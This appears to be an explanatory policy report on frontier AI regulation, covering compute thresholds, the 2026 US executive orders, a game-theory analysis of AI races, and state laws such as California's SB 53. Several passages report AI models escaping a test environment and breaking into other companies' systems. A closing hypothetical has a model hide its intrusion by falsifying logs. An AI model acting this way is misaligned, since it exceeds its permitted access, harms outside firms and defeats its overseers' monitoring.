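# Whether Governments Will Leave Frontier AI Unregulated, and How Else They Are Involved

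## What frontier AI is and what leaving it unregulated would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike programs that do one job, such as recommending videos, a single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and operate other programs. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models (used in ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2023 governments have treated these models as a separate policy subject. They disagree about whether to bind the developers by law, but they have found many other ways to influence them.

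The definition of frontier AI changes as the technology advances, which makes it hard to write into law. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), the term still has no single agreed meaning. A widely used definition, from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues instead defined a frontier model by its potential danger, as a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because regulators have to decide whom to cover before anyone knows what a new model can do. This definition leaves out narrow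 systems, even dangerous ones like a program that searches for toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that it was too imprecise for regulation, and suggested starting with models that take a very large amount of computation to train.

### Who makes it

The computation needed for training is also why so few companies build frontier AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, which are widely used Nvidia chips. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory at 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but the order of magnitude is clear enough. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the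 third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Lack of money, more than an absolute shortage of chips, keeps a sixth company from joining these five developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

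A frontier model would probably be American or Chinese. By Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. *Research and Development* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts a broader class of "notable" models. Its tally for 2025 is 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from a few other places. (The web version gives 59 and 35 for the two leaders, about the same ratio.) China's handicap is hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI computing power produced by the Chinese chipmaker Huawei in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

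The American and Chinese governments' choices matter far more than those of other governments. The United States can regulate every developer at the frontier, and China can regulate the closest followers. Other governments can set conditions for selling a model in their own markets, which gives the European Union considerable power, but they cannot stop a developer from training one in the United States. The seven-month gap also limits what either the United States or China can do alone. If the United States held back a capability, a Chinese developer might well offer something similar within the year.

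### Counting computation

A regulator needs a test that a company can apply to itself, and the usual one is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under California's SB 53, the 2025 law on large developers, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25, above which a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk".

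Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and more computation has generally meant a more capable model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on industry stays low, since only a few companies can manage a frontier training run and each does so once or twice a year.

A rough calculation shows the weakness. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each active parameter (a number the model learns and uses in producing a given piece of text) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro model activates 49 billion parameters, and the data-labelling firm Kili Technology gives its training data as 32 trillion tokens. Then

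6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations,

which is about a tenth of California's line and slightly under Europe's. The sum omits the later stages of training, so the true figure is higher, perhaps high enough to cross the European line. It would have to be ten times higher to cross the Californian one. Yet in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the company reported that this model, at its maximum reasoning effort, matched leading closed models on many measures. Three months later, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it reported roughly equal performance from a base model that activates at most 16 billion parameters. These are a developer's tests of its own products, and matching on many measures is different from matching overall. Even with a generous discount, a fixed line misses models that a regulator would want to know about.

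A training threshold misses more when the capability comes after training. Inference is the computation a model performs each time somebody uses it, and a developer can raise performance by using more of it, for instance by having the model reason for longer or make many attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU, US and UK schemes and found that none attaches any duty to inference. Drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists four ways to stay under a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand an existing model, or use much more computation at inference. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a simple design might need only 10^24 in one that relies on inference. Those figures should not carry much weight, but it is hard to dispute that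 relying on inference can reduce the training a capability needs.

Fixed compute thresholds also cover too many models as time passes, and by 2030 an ordinary commercial model may exceed 10^26 operations. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could in principle have performed 10^26 operations in under a day.

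Ansari concludes that thresholds work as a first screen but not as a complete regime, which seems right. California's legislators anticipated part of the problem and required a yearly review of the definition from 2027. The alternative is to test what a model can do, as in the US executive order of 2 June 2026, which selects models by their cyber capabilities. Capability tests measure something closer to the actual concern, but nobody can run them until a model exists.

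### The American starting point

The figure of 10^26 operations entered US policy as a stopgap. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which drew on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. It required the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training of "dual-use foundation models", on who held the model weights and how they protected them, and on the results of adversarial safety tests. Until the department wrote its own technical criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in about twelve days at full speed, had to report those too. Companies did not need permission to train or release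 a model.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Grok-3 came out. If Epoch AI's estimates are correct, no publicly released model crossed the main threshold while the order was in force. The duty also covered training that was under way or planned, so the order still applied to some work, but not much before it ended.

Five public bodies have done most of the work since. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The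 Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls and can require a company to get a licence before sending a technology abroad. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises how developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act.

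### Three readings of "unregulated"

Someone who predicts that governments will leave frontier AI unregulated could mean any of three things:

1. No binding rule specific to frontier AI exists. A binding rule is a duty that a government can enforce by penalty or order.
2. Such a rule may exist, but nobody enforces it in practice.
3. The government has no influence on frontier AI at all, by rule or by any other means.

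In mid-2026, frontier AI in the US was federally unregulated on the first reading, but its developers were not free of government influence. No federal statute obliged them to submit a model for testing. CAISI did test models, but as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it, nobody in the government or at the companies had any legal obligation to listen. In the same period, the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, by imposing export controls, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer described the Anthropic decision as the outcome of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluation seems to have counted for little. The power to block the models came from general export law, so the government could use it without any rule about frontier AI.

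The second reading is the hardest to check. Fines and orders leave a public record, but their absence may mean either that developers comply or that nobody is looking for violations. A new law will also look unenforced for a while, whatever its regulator intends.

### How far governments go

Between ignoring the technology and owning it, governments have several options.

| Level of involvement | What the government does | Example |
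|---|---|---|
| General law only | Applies liability, copyright and competition law as it would to any business | The default where nothing else exists |
| Voluntary commitments | Asks for promises or access, with no penalty for refusal | The Seoul commitments; CAISI's testing agreements |
| Disclosure duties | Obliges developers to report or publish information | Executive Order 14110; California's SB 53 |
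| Required tests or audits | Obliges developers to undergo examination | A mandatory outside audit of a developer's safety practices |
| Permission before release | Forbids release, or even training, until an authority agrees | The licensing option that Anderljung and colleagues discuss |
| Public ownership | Owns the developer or builds the model itself | A state laboratory training its own frontier model |

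The steps differ in size. Moving from promises to disclosure duties makes breaches punishable but may barely change what companies have to do, because a law can simply require them to publish what they already publish. Promises can also have very little substance. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

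The scale describes standing arrangements, but an alarmed government can act well above its usual level. The Anthropic case looks like a permission regime, although the federal government had formally gone no further than voluntary testing. Placing a country on the scale therefore requires judging both the duties in its law and the powers its officials have used.

It also matters which stage of a model's life a rule covers. A government can regulate training, as Executive Order 14110 did by requiring developers to report planned training runs. It can regulate how developers use a finished model internally, for example to write code or do research. It can also regulate the model's release to outsiders or what customers do with it afterwards, though much of general law already applies to customers' use.

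Internal use is the easiest of these to overlook. A test that applies only before release does not cover a model the developer keeps for itself, however capable. By May 2026, CAISI had evaluated state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so the California legislature had to write separate duties for risks from internal use. On the reading Ansari cites, the EU's AI Act covers internal use with narrow exceptions, but how to apply it to such use has not been worked out.

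Rules on customers work best when the model runs on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, which can see requests and cut off accounts. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, so a rule on the developer can prevent this only if it applies before release.

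## Why governments intervene and why they hold back

How far a government intervenes in frontier AI depends on what its officials expect to gain and lose. Rivalry between states can encourage or discourage intervention. Competition with China is the usual American argument against rules, but also an argument for keeping the most dangerous models under close control.

### Reasons to act

Governments want technology with military uses, and they want to keep it from their enemies. An official can want both without caring much about AI safety in general. In May 2026, while the Trump administration was considering whether to vet models before release, officials were studying whether the models could help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to New York Times reporting in Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release*. IAPP, a professional association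 for privacy specialists, relayed a Politico report that a faction under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn frontier models into weapons.

Harm at home is the more public reason to intervene. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 call, Vice President JD Vance warned the heads of the largest AI companies that new models could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to respond. According to Citizen Digital, officials also wanted to avoid the political fallout from a devastating AI-enabled attack. This fear of blame is a different incentive from fear of harm, and it may lead a government to overreact to a dramatic but unlikely attack and neglect slower damage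 that nobody would trace back to it.

### Reasons to hold back

AI investment has become large enough that governments hesitate to disturb it. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's main adviser on AI, warned that a "reversal" on AI investment could spur a recession. Europe faces similar pressure. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Germany's Chancellor Merz personally lobbied to take regulated industrial products out of the AI Act, shortly before negotiators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The negotiators still kept the EU's framework for the most powerful models, and they had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards were unfinished. Concern for growth seems to have protected European manufacturers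 more than frontier developers.

Governments also lack people who understand the technology. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills of the security agencies. In June, the head of policy in the National Cyber Director's office was planning to leave, which would further reduce technical expertise, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The pace of model releases makes the shortage worse. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy government intervention, pointed out that developers once released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) cite that count in *AI Governance by Phone Call* and say it is an open question whether CAISI could review everything that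 might arrive in a 90-day window. Governments have good reason to hire more experts, and until they do, they also have reason not to promise reviews they lack the staff to carry out.

Some critics worry mainly about the officials who would apply the rules. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected to classified thresholds for government review because most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers would not know whether the rules covered the model they were training. Chilson noted that officials had no firm deadline for deciding which models the review covered or which companies could have early access, and could use these gaps to favor some companies over others. Both comments appear in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Adam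 Thierer of the R Street Institute feared that open-ended orders would let officials extend their control from security to content.

Without rules, officials still have power over AI companies, as the Commerce Department showed when it used export law against Anthropic. Ball himself has called the practice of settling access case by case "opaque and essentially lawless", and Frazier and Rozenshtein quote him in support of an orderly process. They accept that the government might favour some companies, but think such a process is worth that risk. The fear of arbitrary power is a strong objection to secret criteria and a lack of deadlines, but a much weaker one to published rules, which would limit what officials can do.

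### The race argument as a game

American politicians' main argument against regulation has been rivalry with other countries. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The argument is that a rule slows only the developers who must obey it, so a country that regulates alone loses ground to a rival that builds the dangerous technology anyway.

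This logic can be modeled as a simple game in which two states each choose whether to regulate frontier AI or abstain. A state that regulates alone loses 2 in technological lead, and its rival gains 2. A state that abstains suffers an expected domestic harm of *h*. Each cell below shows the state's result first and its rival's second.

| | Rival regulates | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| State regulates | 0, 0 | −2, 2 − h |
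| State abstains | 2 − h, −2 | −h, −h |

If the rival regulates, the state gets 0 by regulating and 2 − *h* by abstaining. If the rival abstains, the state gets −2 by regulating and −*h* by abstaining. In both cases, abstaining is better when *h* is below 2 and regulating is better when *h* is above 2, so the state does not need to guess what its rival will do.

With *h* = 1, both states abstain and each ends at −1, whereas each would have ended at 0 if both had regulated. Neither state gains a lead, and both suffer the harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It supports part of the race argument, since neither state can do better by regulating alone. But it does not show that abstaining is a good outcome, and it gives both states a reason to seek an agreement.

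The conclusion assumes, among other things, that the harm from each state's abstention stays within its own borders. If each abstaining state also inflicts harm *s* on the other, for instance because criminals abroad use its models, neither can reduce the *s* it suffers by regulating, so each still abstains when *h* is below 2. With *h* = 1 and *s* = 1, both end at −2. Harm that crosses borders therefore makes an agreement more valuable without giving either state more reason to act alone. It can even weaken the case for acting alone, because *h* should include only the harm that a state's own rules would prevent. If Chinese developers match an American capability within seven months (their average lag), an American restriction mostly provides time to repair vulnerable systems.

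Another assumption is that regulation sacrifices much of a state's lead. If the loss from regulating alone is *c* instead of 2, a state should regulate whenever *h* exceeds *c*, and for many rules *c* is small. Suppose 2 is the loss from giving up the whole seven-month American lead, about 213 days, and the loss rises in proportion to the delay. The loss would then be about 0.85 for a 90-day review and 0.28 for a 30-day review. With *h* = 1, the United States should accept either one, even alone. The proportions are invented, but 2 is probably too high for a short review before release, since a developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one. A duty to publish safety documents should cause even less loss. However, thezvi observed that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle, reviews could queue up, and a month's delay would do more damage to the lead if AI progress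 sped up.

States may also misjudge *h*. If the true figure is 3 and officials believe it is 1, they abstain and suffer 3 to avoid losing 2. If the true figure is 0.5 and they believe it is 3, they regulate alone and lose 2 to prevent 0.5. Because the decision depends on whether *h* exceeds 2, a modest change of estimate, from 1.8 to 2.2, reverses it, so policy can change abruptly even when the evidence has built up gradually. Nobody measures *h* directly, and the developers and investors best placed to inform officials about it have money at stake in the answer.

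The two states can cooperate if they play the game repeatedly, even though they would not in a single round. Suppose each will stop regulating for good once the other breaks an understanding to regulate. With *h* = 1, a state that breaks it gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. Keeping the understanding is worthwhile if the state values each round at least half as much as the one before. In general the required fraction is 1 − *h*/2, so greater harm makes cooperation easier. This works only if each state can see what the other is doing and neither expects to win the race outright.

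There are some signs of interest in an agreement. The June 2026 executive order left Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent free to explore a similar framework with China, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. More than 1,100 technology workers and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei later urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for managing the pace of AI development, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

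### The American reversal of 2026

The Trump administration changed its position on AI regulation unusually quickly. In 2025 it wanted less regulation at every level. It revoked President Biden's order and supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, according to Jordamøn. In December Trump signed an order against state rules instead. Sacks, the chief advocate of this approach, stepped down as the White House's "AI czar" in late March 2026 but continued to advise the president.

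On 7 April Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. The company had an obvious interest in making its product sound powerful, but outside evidence supported its main point. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the model was a step up from earlier frontier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-stage attacks.

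Three days after the announcement, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called finance leaders together to discuss the threat, according to GZERO Media. A White House briefing added to Vance's alarm, and his call with the chief executives followed. The administration then asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access. By early May it was considering a formal review of new models, but officials disagreed about what kind. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a process like drug approval, and colleagues including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly disowned the idea, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to run the testing.

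Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May, but the White House called it off about three hours before the ceremony. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to the president since the previous evening. Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan, but he now argued that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory, according to the Politico account that Kahn cites. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation".

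Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the order. The opposition came from an investor and the heads of two competing developers, and it worked because they could reach the president directly.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed almost the same text. The main change was to shorten the early access that developers would voluntarily offer the government, from up to 90 days to up to 30. According to WIRED, senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, and executives at several of the largest AI companies had made a similar point about their increasingly powerful models. He approved the order once he felt that the industry would accept 30 days.

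The calls of 21 May gained Sacks little more than 60 days, whatever he had won earlier. A source told Axios, for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that he had secured the shorter window and a voluntary framework, and had pushed for language ruling out compulsory licensing. But the leaked May draft, as Frazier and Rozenshtein describe it, was already voluntary and already contained that language. Sean Cooksey, formerly Vance's counsel, concluded in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won on timing but "lost the war".

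Mythos best explains why the administration began to act. The first high-level meeting came within days, and Vance and Bessent, who became closely involved, talked about the kind of attack that the model made easier. In the game's terms, Mythos raised their estimate of *h*. But it does not explain why Trump refused on 21 May and agreed on 2 June. WIRED's account mentions no new capability or attack between those dates. By the time he agreed, the review had become two thirds shorter, and the order's supporters inside the White House had kept trying to persuade him.

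Other causes are hard to rule out. Sacks left his post before the Mythos announcement, and Wiles and Bessent had told associates that they planned to take a more active role in AI policy. Populist opposition to AI was also growing. Weigel had described it in November 2025 as stronger than many people in both parties expected, and in the week of the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A midterm election was five months away. These pressures might have produced some kind of order without Mythos, but later.

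Most of what is known about motives also comes from unnamed officials describing a dispute they took part in. Even basic facts remain uncertain. After the signing, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos, in a controlled exercise, broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, in which the model only found vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. If the president's advisers knew of such results in May, those results may have mattered more than anything in the published accounts.

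The change was also small, since the order put no binding rule on developers. The case is good evidence that a demonstrated capability can make a government hostile to regulation want early access to models, but it provides little evidence that the same government would bind developers by law.

### The summer incidents

The next shock came from the developers' own tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI did not notice for about a week. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* recounts that on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Officials had until then worried mostly about people using models to attack,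 but in these cases the models entered real systems without anyone intending it.

Congress responded within days. By 23 July House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Groups of House Democrats wrote to both companies in August. By September senators from both parties were questioning OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*), and ten representatives, including Republicans, had asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately.

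Trump moved the other way, saying in August that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business" and in September calling fears about AI a "hoax". The representatives published their letter when the House was about to leave a day early for its election recess, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

The incidents were arguably more alarming than the Mythos announcement, but they led to less federal action in the months that followed. One likely reason is that the demands after the incidents came mostly from Congress, where a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs the president's approval. After Mythos, a few senior officials could arrange meetings and draft an order that only the president had to sign.

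### Public opinion and campaign money

American polls consistently find support for AI rules. In a Gallup poll from September 2025, 80% of US adults favoured government rules to keep AI safe and data secure, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Gallup's question is among the most useful because it mentions a trade-off. A poll of Republican voters, published on 22 May 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, found that 79% favoured government safety tests before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that pose a national security threat. Kahn, who reported the results, gives no sample size. The wording of the second question also makes agreement likely, since few people would want the government unable to stop something already described as a threat.

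Advocacy groups have produced much of the more specific polling. In AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 55% of voters in states with close Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its growth. For a separate poll of House districts, the institute questioned 2,830 likely voters online between 17 and 21 January 2026.

Polls by news organisations that asked broader questions have found similar unease. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported on 21 October 2026 found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). In NBC's exit poll that November, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

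Voters can dislike AI without demanding frontier regulation, and for many the immediate issue was data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit interviews with thousands of voters that data centres were a major factor for more than half of them, though not the most important one. Earlier CBS News polling had traced the opposition to worries about the environment and local resources. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by blocking a data centre without regulating AI models.

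Both sides of the regulatory dispute spent heavily in that election, mainly through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its funders include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter oversight, and half of the $80 million raised by its affiliate, Public First Action, came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results shortly after the vote:

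| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 (two races uncalled) | 10 of 17 |

The winning percentages, about 85% and 59%, are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In June, Fortune (2026) described that month's New York primary as the only race so far in which both sides had fought over the same seat. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. The victory also had drawbacks for Leading the Future, because it mobilised AI safety advocates and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees.

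In November Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. But neither group's money explains why Democrats did well across the country. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that both groups had largely withdrawn from direct support of candidates in the general election.

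Campaign spending does not reliably win a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The group's opponents still have the harder task. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters must assemble a broad coalition to pass a law that 41 senators or a presidential veto could block.

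## Statutes in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but three states have. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a rewritten version in 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The United States has had binding rules specific to frontier AI since California's law took effect in January 2026. The three laws share so much wording that they are easiest to understand as one mechanism. A developer must write down how it will manage catastrophic risks, publish the document, follow it, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong.

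### How disclosure became the model

California and New York both started with stronger bills than the ones they enacted. SB 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included deployment prohibitions, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). SB 53 dropped all three and kept transparency and incident reporting.

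New York's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* gives the threshold as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The state could have sued violators for between $10 million and $30 million, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she and the legislature agreed to align it with California's law. The rewrite dropped the release ban and cut the penalties to a tenth of their original size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it also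 placed the heaviest duties on fewer companies, which it defined by revenue instead of computation.

Illinois's SB 315 restored one of the dropped provisions by requiring independent safety audits of frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to do so.

Political resistance explains much of this history, but disclosure can also be defended on its merits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology.

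### Who has to do what

All three laws have two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, protects model weights from theft, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models it uses internally. The framework addresses "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological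 or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It sets no standard for how good those explanations must be. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) goes slightly further by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail" and letting a state office add reporting requirements by regulation.

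A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. In that report, a large developer must summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. Large developers must also periodically send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models. Officials keep these summaries confidential.

The strongest duty may be that a company must comply with its own framework. A published promise to withhold a model that crosses some danger threshold becomes enforceable. But the company can rewrite the promise and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so in principle it could weaken a rule, release the model and explain the change afterwards.

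| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
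| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalties in this table apply only to large developers. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it had much revenue. It would still have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but none of the three laws sets a fine for a start-up that does neither.

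The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer that perfectly follows a weak framework could still receive a clean report.

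### One incident under three laws

A hypothetical case shows how reporting works. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model the company uses internally to write software has broken into another firm's servers. Repairs will cost that firm $40 million, but nobody is injured.

The developer probably has nothing to report in any of the three states, because their shared definition of a "critical safety incident" has only four branches:

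1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights without authorisation, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

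The break-in involves a loss of control but no injury, and $40 million is far below $1 billion. Unauthorised access to another company's computers is not on the list, so the real intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would have qualified only if they fitted one of the four branches.

Suppose that at noon on Wednesday the engineers discover that the model had also falsified its activity logs to hide the intrusion from the company's monitoring. The fourth branch now seems to apply, although the company still has to judge whether the deception shows increased catastrophic risk. If the company immediately decides that it does, reports are due in New York and Illinois by noon on Saturday, 6 March, and in California by Thursday, 18 March. If the company also learned that the model had disabled hospital equipment and put patients in imminent danger, all three laws would require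 it to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

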